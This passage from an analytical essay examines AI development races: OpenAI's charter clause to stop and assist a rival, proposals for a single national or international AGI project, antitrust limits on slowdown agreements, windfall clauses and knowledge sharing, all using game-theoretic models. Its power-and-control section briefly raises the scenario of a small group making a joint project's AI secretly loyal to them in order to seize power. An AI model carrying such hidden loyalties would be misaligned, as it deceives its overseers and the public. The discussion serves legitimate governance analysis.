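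OpenAI's requirement that the rival be safety-conscious has the opposite effect. A leader that passes the test raises its payoff from 0.2 to 1, a large reward for having been careful. But developers can respond to the reward only if they know the test in advance, and OpenAI has not specified one. A test based on a developer's record would also be more effective than one based on its promises, because any leader would promise to be careful in exchange for help.

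The same requirement raises a harder question about why the leader is taking risks. The leader in the example is at 0.2 only because the runner-up is close behind, and it becomes fully safe once that pressure is gone. Another leader might stay at 0.2 regardless, because it is overconfident or does not believe in the danger. The runner-up would then get 0.1 whether it stopped or not, and any help that made the leader faster would bring the same dangerous AI sooner. The two leaders look alike from outside during the race, so refusing to help any leader with a poor record guards against the one that would stay reckless but also keeps the other under the pressure that made it reckless.

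It also matters who applies the test. Under OpenAI's clause, the trailing developer would apparently apply it, and could escape its promise by finding the leader unsafe. An outside judge, such as a regulator, would have less to gain from either answer.

### The clause since 2018

For several years the clause had some legal support. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the company's operating agreement placed its mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit.

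In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure. Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff, opposed it. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the proposal did not mention the Charter or the clause. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, then obtained concessions before letting the change go ahead in October 2025.

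The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, which the parties describe as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and neither party can end the agreement alone. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions.

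Not For Private Gain took this to mean that OpenAI had committed itself to the clause again. It seems at least as natural to read it as a duty to publish the Charter, but not necessarily to follow it. The campaign accepts that the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, and in November 2025 it was not there. OpenAI must also give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as changing the company's mission or moving its headquarters out of the state, but changes to the Charter are not on the list.

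The memorandum may indirectly support the clause. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. If stopping to help a rival counted as such a decision, they would have to ignore what it cost investors. But OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions, as Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in September.

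The people who would decide whether to stop also have reasons to keep racing. The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, still controls the company, and all but two of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review one year after the agreement. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the race. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, valued its stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) and wrote that the stake would grow with the company's success. OpenAI would lose far more by stopping today than the nonprofit would have lost in 2018. In the model's terms, its enmity has risen. In the three-developer example, when enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the runner-up's gain from leaving falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

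In March 2026 an argument appeared that the clause's trigger had already been met. Public forecasts by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, give some support to part of this argument. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying that AGI would probably arrive during the current president's term. Later in 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, he predicted that OpenAI would reach what he regards as AGI by the end of the year, at least internally. If he is right, AGI is within the two-year horizon.

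The rest of the argument is harder to make, because Altman's later forecast was about OpenAI's own system, while the clause applies when a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival gets close first. OpenAI also described the two-year test only as a typical condition and left the specifics to a later agreement, so it would be difficult to prove that the trigger had or had not been met.

On 26 April 2026 Altman published *Our principles* (2026), a list of five principles to guide OpenAI's work. They do not include the clause. In the closest passage, Altman expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That allows for a pause and some cooperation, but he named no trigger and did not promise to stop competing with anyone.

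OpenAI's website still displayed the Charter with the clause in full in June 2026, after the new principles came out, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. This contradicts a commentator's conclusion in *Their principles* that the clause was gone. Altman's text does not mention the Charter or withdraw it.

The clause may still have lost influence. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) named the five April principles as the guide to its work. The first is to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, which is difficult to reconcile with helping one rival to an uncontested lead. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing such concentration.

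OpenAI could clear up the uncertainty in a few sentences. Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm, in its first annual report on its mission, whether it still stands by the stop-and-assist clause, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out. Useful preparation might include setting criteria for which rivals qualify, naming who would decide whether a rival meets them, and listing what OpenAI would hand over.

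OpenAI also seems to be the only leading developer to have published such a promise. Not For Private Gain describes the clause as separating OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company. A secret promise would be of little use, since the leader becomes more careful only if it knows that the runner-up will stop.

A promise by one developer covers only some of the ways a race can turn out. In the three-developer example, OpenAI's clause would matter only if OpenAI were the runner-up. If OpenAI were first or third, the runner-up, whose departure could make the race safer, would have made no promise. If each developer were equally likely to be in each position, OpenAI would be the runner-up in a third of races, and the clause would apply in those only if the leader passed the test.

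## Would a single joint project remove the race?

OpenAI's promise would take one developer out of the race, while a joint project would replace all the competing developers with a single organisation, leaving nobody to overtake it. In the models, this nearly eliminates the risk of an accident if the project includes everyone who could compete with it and is willing to go slowly. Real proposals often fail to meet one of these conditions, and they also raise the question of who would control such a powerful project.

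### One developer in the models

In the 2013 model, a lone developer chooses complete safety because it wins whatever it does and its expected payoff equals its safety level, s. The model's formulas apply only to two or more developers. With µ at 0.5 and enmity at 1, putting n = 1 into µ/(en) would wrongly give a safety level of 0.5, because the formula assumes that a developer can cut safety to take a win from a rival.

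In Polborn's model, the risk is highest with two rivals. With the values used earlier, it would rise as five developers merged into two, then vanish when those two merged, because a lone developer gains nothing by loosening its AI's restraints. Mergers that stopped at two developers would therefore leave everyone worse off than before.

Gan's hurdle, Nr + κ(N − 1)π, equals r when N is 1, the same as under a common rule. He states the formula for two or more laboratories, but it extends naturally to one, because a lone project has no rivals and bears all the hazard it creates. His comparison between racing laboratories and a common rule therefore also holds between racing laboratories and a joint project.

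| Who is developing | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One project and one equal outside rival | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One project that may finish at most a year later than the race would | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One project with no rival and no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

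If Gan starts from a 25 percent risk in the race instead of 75 percent, a common rule lowers it to just under 4 percent.

The project in the last row almost stops capability research for nearly six years, so its leaders would need a lot of patience. They keep delaying as long as another month removes more hazard than the share of value they lose by waiting, which Gan sets at 0.0025 a month. His figures imply that the risk would be 12 percent if they lost 0.0075 a month and 33 percent if they lost 0.0275. The highest rate would fit an official who cared only about success while in office and expected to stay there about three years.

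Waiting helps in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. If that research produced no new knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure to existing systems, and neither a single project nor three racing laboratories would slow down.

The 6 percent figure also depends on the assumption that, at a given speed, one laboratory is as dangerous as three together. If each laboratory instead carries its own fixed hazard, a lone project would move somewhat faster but face a risk of only about 4 percent. In both versions, Gan has the project weigh only its own stake against the danger, leaving out the harm to everyone else, so a project run for profit could still take more risk than the public would accept.

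### Four designs

Companies could merge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some circumstances. OpenAI's charter clause on assisting a rival project seems to be the closest thing to an actual merger offer, if assisting meant that the runner-up handed over everything it had.

In a research joint venture, the companies stay separate and pool only part of their work. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide from 2026, describes an arrangement in which laboratories invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own development timetable. They would all still be racing. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would respond by speeding up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

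A government could set up a national project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This design would end the domestic race in order to compete harder internationally, so the project would not proceed with the patience on which the models' result depends. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests a more cooperative approach, in which the government works with other countries on technology for verifying AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions in 1988.

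The fourth design is an international project. The research organisation Forethought sets out unusually specific terms for one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that built the first global satellite communications network.

- **Members.** The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.
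- **Votes.** The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- **Development.** The project would hire one or more existing companies and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.
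- **Safeguards.** Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down.

Forethought wants the project to do large training runs so that it would be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought accepts that AGI would probably arrive earlier as a result, even though the plan is meant to reduce risk.

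Under several other plans, only an international laboratory could train AI using more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the limit is 10²³ FLOP for Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory and 10²⁴ for Miotti and Wasil's Multinational AGI Consortium. Forethought's draft treaty would require members to get the project's approval for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, ten thousand times Bilge's limit.

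CERN, the European physics laboratory, is another common model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a July 2024 Euractiv article reporting that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had given a nod to a €100 billion "CERN for AI". Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that Intelsat is a useful addition to the CERN and Manhattan Project models because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, and less for science or war.

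Intelsat's history also shows how a joint project can lose its monopoly. Its permanent agreements took effect in 1973, and domestic satellite systems began competing with it that decade, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Regional systems followed in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001. A few years without rivals might be enough for a joint AI project, but only if the dangerous period fell within those years.

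### A cautious public project beside private rivals

A public project may slow private developers without absorbing them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-backed project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome in some environments. One reason is that AGI may then come from the safer developer. The other, according to UChicago Harris, is that private firms may become more cautious when a competitor convincingly commits to going slowly.

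A simplified race with invented numbers illustrates the second effect. Each developer divides a budget between speed and safety. One that spent everything on speed would reach AGI in a year on average, and one that spent half would take two. A developer's AI fails with a probability equal to the share of its budget spent on speed, and a failure leaves every developer with nothing. Rewards lose about 10 percent of their value each year. Two private firms would each spend 36 percent of their budget on speed. If one of them became a public project that spent only 10 percent, the other would cut its share to 29 percent, because it could take longer without much danger of losing the race.

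Adding the public project without removing a private firm has the opposite effect in this example. The two private firms increase their spending on speed from 36 to 38 percent because one more developer might beat them. Adding the project can still reduce the risk if firms consider a catastrophe bad enough. Suppose a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, and the public project is completely safe. Three private firms would then slow down very slightly when it joined, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 14 to 11 percent. Most of this fall comes from the chance that the public project finishes first.

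Gan calculates that if one of three racing laboratories alone adopts the pace that a common rule would set, the other two reduce research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would bring.

When one laboratory falls back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They have a better chance of winning the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But with fewer serious contenders, a head start can also become more valuable. In Gan's model with N laboratories, when one falls back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each laboratory keeps without winning. For three laboratories, that is three times the value. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

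### Rivals outside the project

Merging the developers of one country or alliance could make the race with others worse. If three laboratories pooled their computing power and kept using half of it for research, they would finish the takeoff period in about 12.5 months instead of 18, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates.

A faster project might still lead to a safer race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a larger American lead over China would leave more time to pause later. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety also rises with its lead over the runner-up when capabilities are public. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and then the American lead might not grow. Bureaucracy could also slow the Western project, and a government that had founded it to beat China would find pausing politically difficult. Forethought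 considers the overall effect unclear, although its best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

Many supporters of a national project believe that superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if this is true, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. The argument is weaker if AI's military benefits arrive gradually, since other states would then have time to keep up.

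An international project could try to include its rivals or pay them not to compete. Under Forethought's Intelsat plan, countries that stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the equity, access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose all AI-related trade. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. China seems unlikely to accept a minority stake in a project under American control, especially if it believed the military argument. But even an offer that China refused might persuade smaller competitors to stop.

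### Power and control

A single joint project would have no competitor able to expose its wrongdoing or offer people an alternative. For this reason, Forethought judged in 2024 that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though it stressed its uncertainty. It worried that a small group could make the AI secretly loyal to themselves and use it to seize permanent power. With fewer independent experts outside the project, people might not notice in time.

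As a safeguard, Forethought also suggests limiting the project to initial training and safety testing. The project could then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Forethought acknowledges that these limits would be a matter of policy, and that a project with enough power could ignore them.

The Intelsat plan divides control among governments, and Forethought tentatively considers it better than a purely American project or regulated private development. But the two-thirds voting rule might not stop the United States from deciding alone. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the equity in non-voting shares. If they bought all of it, and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent, which is enough for a two-thirds majority without any other country.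 The other founders could still block a decision under a separate rule that two-thirds of them must agree, but the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that rule for major decisions.

In Gan's model, a common rule for three separate laboratories gives the same 6 percent accident risk as a joint project. A government able to enforce such a rule could therefore reduce the risk without creating a monopoly. A joint project is more attractive if the rule is hard to enforce, because one organisation is easier to supervise than several.

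A single project may also rely on a single approach to safety. Forethought notes that competing developers have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A joint project would lose some of this outside criticism, but it would also have fewer systems that could fail. A variety of approaches therefore makes people safer only if someone can use one developer's knowledge to find or contain another's mistake. Separate teams inside the project could preserve some of this checking by trying different methods and testing each other's work.

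Those teams might also race one another, as Forethought warns. The companies that hope to run the project might race too. Every leading company would have a reason to be ahead when the Intelsat plan's members chose a contractor, just as it would if a government were handing out licences. Forethought's proposal would remove part of this problem for countries by fixing the founders' shares in advance.

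Limiting development first is another way to avoid a sprint before the project starts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one of the conditions for ending an international agreement on limits, an idea from Scher and colleagues (2025). Outside developers would stay under the original limits after the project began. But this would require perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and the project could become powerful relative to any one of them.

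### What competition law allows

American competition law is most lenient towards research joint ventures, which leave the race in place, and much stricter about arrangements that would end or slow it.

A merger is illegal under the Clayton Act if it may substantially lessen competition, and merging all the leading AI developers almost certainly would. The companies could argue that less competition means fewer accidents, but their defense would rely on the same loss of competition that the law exists to prevent.

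The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research joint ventures some protection. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance under the Act applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying ventures and to the development of standards. Under this rule, a court weighs the benefits of an arrangement against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. A venture can still lose, and Holland & Knight describe the protection as only partial.

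An agreement to slow down is riskier because a court could treat it as a promise among competitors to restrict output. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output are illegal "per se", which means the court does not consider their benefits. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would probably not save an agreement that a court had put in this category. The wording and structure of an agreement therefore matter, because a shared safety test that happens to delay a release is easier to defend than a shared decision to delay it.

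Lawyers disagree about how a court would classify a slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks that the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of developing safety procedures together. Clubic also cites a European case in which carmakers cooperated on reducing emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines. The case suggests that a joint safety standard is most vulnerable to an antitrust challenge when it stops a developer from being safer than the others.

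Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that four subscribers to AI services sued these companies in an American court in September 2026. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

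Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect established companies from new competitors.

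Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. That precedent would help laboratories warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but it does not clearly cover an agreement about how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

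General guidance on collaboration between competitors is also missing. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a July 2026 commentary, notes that the government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024. The Justice Department and the FTC were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

In the meantime, companies can describe a planned venture to the Antitrust Division, which replies with a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge the venture. The Division relaunched this service in July 2026, but a month later it withdrew a letter from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). If a joint project needed almost six years to finish safely, as in Gan's model, the companies could not count on a letter lasting that long. Legislation would give the project firmer protection, and a national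 or international project would probably need legislation anyway to stop others from competing with it.

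## Can sharing the prize or the technology weaken the race?

A joint project ends the race if it includes all the competitors. Competitors that stay separate may take fewer risks if they have less to lose by coming second. In the 2013 model, having less to lose corresponds to lower enmity, e, which leads to more safety. Developers could promise to share the winnings or the knowledge they are racing to acquire. Customers and governments could also reduce the advantage of arriving first.

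### A promise to give away the winnings

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any historically unprecedented profits, for example profits above 1 percent of the world's economic output. The clause was designed to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality, not to prevent accidents.

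Their illustrative scale works like tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any profits above 10 percent. A company whose profits equalled 2 percent of world output would give away about a tenth of them. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

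Because such profits are unlikely, the promise has a low expected cost when a company makes it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, describes a hypothetical company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 and owing $488 billion a year forever. It puts the present value of the expected cost at about $650 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

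Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the 2013 model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and every developer values the donated part at 1 − d. The quantity d is the donation enmity. At d = 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The winner and the losers value the donated part equally, so they compete only for the rest. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e, while a safe win is now worth 1 − τd. Dividing one by the other gives the enmity that determines how the developers behave:

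e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If d is 1, this equals e whatever the pledge, so donations to causes that the developers detest make nobody safer.

The table applies the formulas of Bova and colleagues to two developers who know each other's capabilities, with µ at 2, enmity at 0.5 and donation enmity at 0.4.

| Share of the prize given away | Effective enmity | Probability of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
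|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 23% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 22% | 0.576 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 15% | 0.575 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 4% | 0.591 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.600 |

The brackets in the original proposal look too low to do much for safety. They would take about 10 percent of profits in the example above and never more than 47 percent. In that example, a pledge of about 10 percent would also leave the developers slightly worse off than no pledge, because they would give up money for little added safety. They would do better to sign a very strong clause or none. If they valued the donations more, with d at 0.2, every pledge in the table would make them better off.

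### Which developers would sign

A company that signed alone would give up profits while its rivals kept theirs. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that each company compares a race in which everyone is bound with one in which nobody is.

Before anyone knows who is ahead, developers gain from promising to give away everything, as long as d is no higher than 1 minus the payoff they expect without the clause. In the two-developer example, the limit is 0.42. With five developers, the race is more dangerous, so each expects less from it and the limit rises to 0.67. They would then sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival's success. Bova and colleagues find the same pattern when enmity is higher or µ is lower.

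A clause can still work after the developers learn their positions. In the earlier example, three developers have capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, and the leader's safety is only 0.2. With donation enmity at 0.4, a pledge of 87 percent is just enough to make the leader completely safe. The leader's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.65 and the runner-up's from 0.1 to 0.59. The runner-up does better than the 0.5 it would get by leaving the race, and no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake the leader. The leader would gain more if the runner-up left for good, but could not count on that.

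A leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe without the clause has no reason to sign. If the clause takes effect only if every developer signs, that leader's refusal doesn't reduce safety, but in a close race one developer's refusal would cancel the clause for all of them.

Bova and colleagues call the clause highly credible because developers rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead. This reason applies only until the race ends. Once the leader in the example has won safely, it can keep the whole prize, worth 1, or honour its promise and keep 0.65. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If the runner-up expects the leader not to pay, enmity returns to 0.5 and the leader's safety to 0.2, so the clause needs an enforcer that can make the winner pay, however rich and powerful it has become.

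A tax would have a stronger enforcer than a clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be preferable overall, but note that companies can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and that a clause can distribute money across borders. Distributing money across borders also matters for safety, because a Chinese developer would have little reason to worry less about losing the race if the American winner's taxes were spent only in the United States.

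No AI company seems to have adopted a windfall clause. The OpenAI Foundation promised to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*), but a fixed sum does not grow with the prize. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI does grow with the prize, which makes it more like a windfall clause, but it binds no other developer. All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). This may weaken the founders' financial reasons to race, but it does not change those of the company's investors.

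### Making it matter less who arrives first

Developers could also have less reason to hurry if speed mattered less in deciding who wins, even if the winner still kept the whole prize. In Gan's model of three laboratories, each keeps its existing business if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also receives a prize worth three times as much as one of those businesses. Gan keeps the prize fixed and varies κ, which sets how sharply a head start improves the odds of winning.

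| Contest for the prize | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as sharp | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half as sharp | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Arrival date has no effect on who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

A head start still helps when the sharpness is halved. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win 44 percent of the time instead of 55 percent.

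Shrinking the prize has the same effect as lowering κ, because the incentive to race depends on κ multiplied by π, the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. If the laboratories agreed to split half the prize equally and compete only for the rest, π would halve, and by Gan's formula the risk would again fall to 49 percent. Competitors who pooled profits this way would probably face serious antitrust problems.

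How much of the danger the contest appears to cause depends on which remedy is applied first. In the table, ending the contest comes first and closes 91 percent of the gap between the 75 percent risk in the race and the 6 percent risk under a common rule. Gan also tries the opposite order, first making each laboratory count all the hazard from its own research, instead of a third of it, while the contest continues. This lowers the risk to 33 percent, and ending the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap.

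The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning, were three times as large. Removing either cause therefore also removes much of the other's effect. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

The contest matters less if the race is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model assuming a 25 percent risk at full speed, the contest's share is 69 percent if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, with an average of 44 percent. All these shares also depend on how he calibrated the contest.

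Other models find an effect in the same direction. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of winning. In Polborn's model with two developers, halving α, which determines how decisive a small advantage is, lowers the risk from 42 to 26 percent.

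It is less clear how anyone would change κ. Gan mentions that developers gain less from reaching a market early when customers can switch to a later model. A government could make switching easier by requiring AI companies to let customers move their data, or it could divide its own contracts among several suppliers. Neither measure would help much if the prize were a lasting military advantage, or if the first developer could use its AI to keep extending its lead.

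### Giving discoveries to the developer behind

A leader can also share knowledge with a rival in exchange for the rival's agreement to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models this bargain between two states.

In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery that brings immediate benefits, and it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery could complete transformative AI, which rewards the state that gets there first and harms the other for the rest of the game. At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the trailing state.

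Under the bargain, the trailing state does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery for itself. If the leader fails to share or the trailing state starts research, they go back to racing permanently.

Both states can gain. The leader is sure to arrive first, and the trailing state receives a growing stock of useful technology without paying to develop it. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state experiments and the other receives technology the leader has already tested.

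Whether the two states agree depends on how far apart they are. If ordinary discoveries bring small benefits, a state that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without any payment. If the benefits are larger and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the states may agree only when the gap is moderate. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain holds when the trailing state is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader, and if it is three behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share.

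Lowering the stakes in this example prevents a deal. When the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, the trailing state would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to offer one. Sharing the prize and sharing technology may therefore work against each other, because a leader that minds losing less will give up less to keep a rival out.

Sharing knowledge can work where paying cash fails. If the leader pays cash, it keeps pulling ahead until the trailing state is no longer a threat, and then it can stop paying. The trailing state expects this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the trailing state close enough to restart the race if the leader cheats. The runner-up's ability to return to the race was a weakness under OpenAI's clause, but here it deters the leader from cheating. For other parameter values in the model, only cash works.

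Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive when one side's compliance cannot be verified, though they don't test removing verification for both sides at once. A trailing state that can do research in secret may still choose not to, because the research costs money, an accident would expose it, and it cannot openly use what it finds. A leader that can hide its discoveries can promise to hand one over on a fixed schedule. This arrangement may collapse through bad luck, since a leader that has discovered nothing new looks the same as one that is cheating. Both results hold only for some parameter values, and Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need at least a way to detect large-scale cheating.

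Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, while about 40 could develop them. The treaty only partly explains this difference, since many of the states that could build nuclear weapons but haven't rely on an ally's for protection.

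The evidence on sharing is mixed. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely, and another scholar found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. The promise not to build weapons may therefore have been valuable even though the civilian help given in return was dangerous.

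AI could be a harder case than nuclear technology. Inspectors can watch for the enrichment of uranium to weapons grade, but the knowledge behind a useful AI model may be much the same as the knowledge needed to build a more dangerous one. The leader also can't take back knowledge it has shared. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives a similar warning about missile technology, where a recipient can keep, use and pass on knowledge after a single transfer.

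Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could instead let the trailing state use its AI without revealing how it works. This would spread less knowledge, but the trailing state would fall further behind in its ability to build AI. The leader could then cut off access once it no longer feared a race, just as it could stop paying cash.

### Publishing every discovery

Gan considers a much more radical form of sharing, in which every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, so all the laboratories reach each stage together. In his model, this lowers research to the level a common rule would set and lowers the risk to the same 6 percent.

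Part of the explanation is that nobody can get ahead, so research no longer improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. But ending the contest would by itself leave the risk at 12 percent. Publication also means that, with three laboratories, extra research by one adds as much danger as before but brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much, because its effort is now a third of a shared effort. Each laboratory therefore weighs speed against danger in the same proportion as the group would.

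Publication is safer here because companies aren't rewarded for research that rivals can copy. Economists usually worry that this lack of reward will lead companies to do too little research.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. A laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps its head start until then. If it keeps some research private, it again has a reason to speed up. Foreign rivals, which his model leaves out, can also read what it publishes. Releasing a finished AI model would not be enough by itself, since the laboratory could still keep the methods for building the next one secret. Revealing how much computing power goes to safety research would not be enough either.

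The 2013 model raises a more serious concern, because publication could narrow the leader's margin over the runner-up. In the three-developer example, if published research raised the runner-up's capability from 0.7 to 0.75 and left the leader's unchanged, the leader's safety would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. If their capabilities became equal, the leader's safety would fall to zero.

The models disagree because Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of each laboratory's computing power, so a laboratory can get ahead only through capability research. In the 2013 model, developers with identical knowledge can still win by cutting safety. If real laboratories could gain customers by testing for two weeks instead of two months, publication might lead them to compete on how quickly they release systems instead of on making discoveries.

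Gan's hazard also covers only failures and loss of control at the laboratories themselves, not the danger that someone else will use published findings to build a weapon or train a powerful AI carelessly. That danger grows with the number of people who can use the findings, which is largest when everything is published. Knowledge spreads less under Stafford and Trager's bargain, because only one state receives it, after agreeing to conditions, and the leader can withhold its newest work. Their model also includes only the effects on the two competitors, and they suggest that for the most dangerous technologies, banning some research may be better for humanity than sharing.

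Laboratories could publish only to one another. This would preserve more of Gan's effect than a bargain with one rival, and reveal less to outsiders than full publication. Gan notes that a domestic group would need to keep foreign developers out. Every member would also have to prevent theft, since a single leak would give outsiders the whole group's work.

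## Does paying for safety make the race safer?

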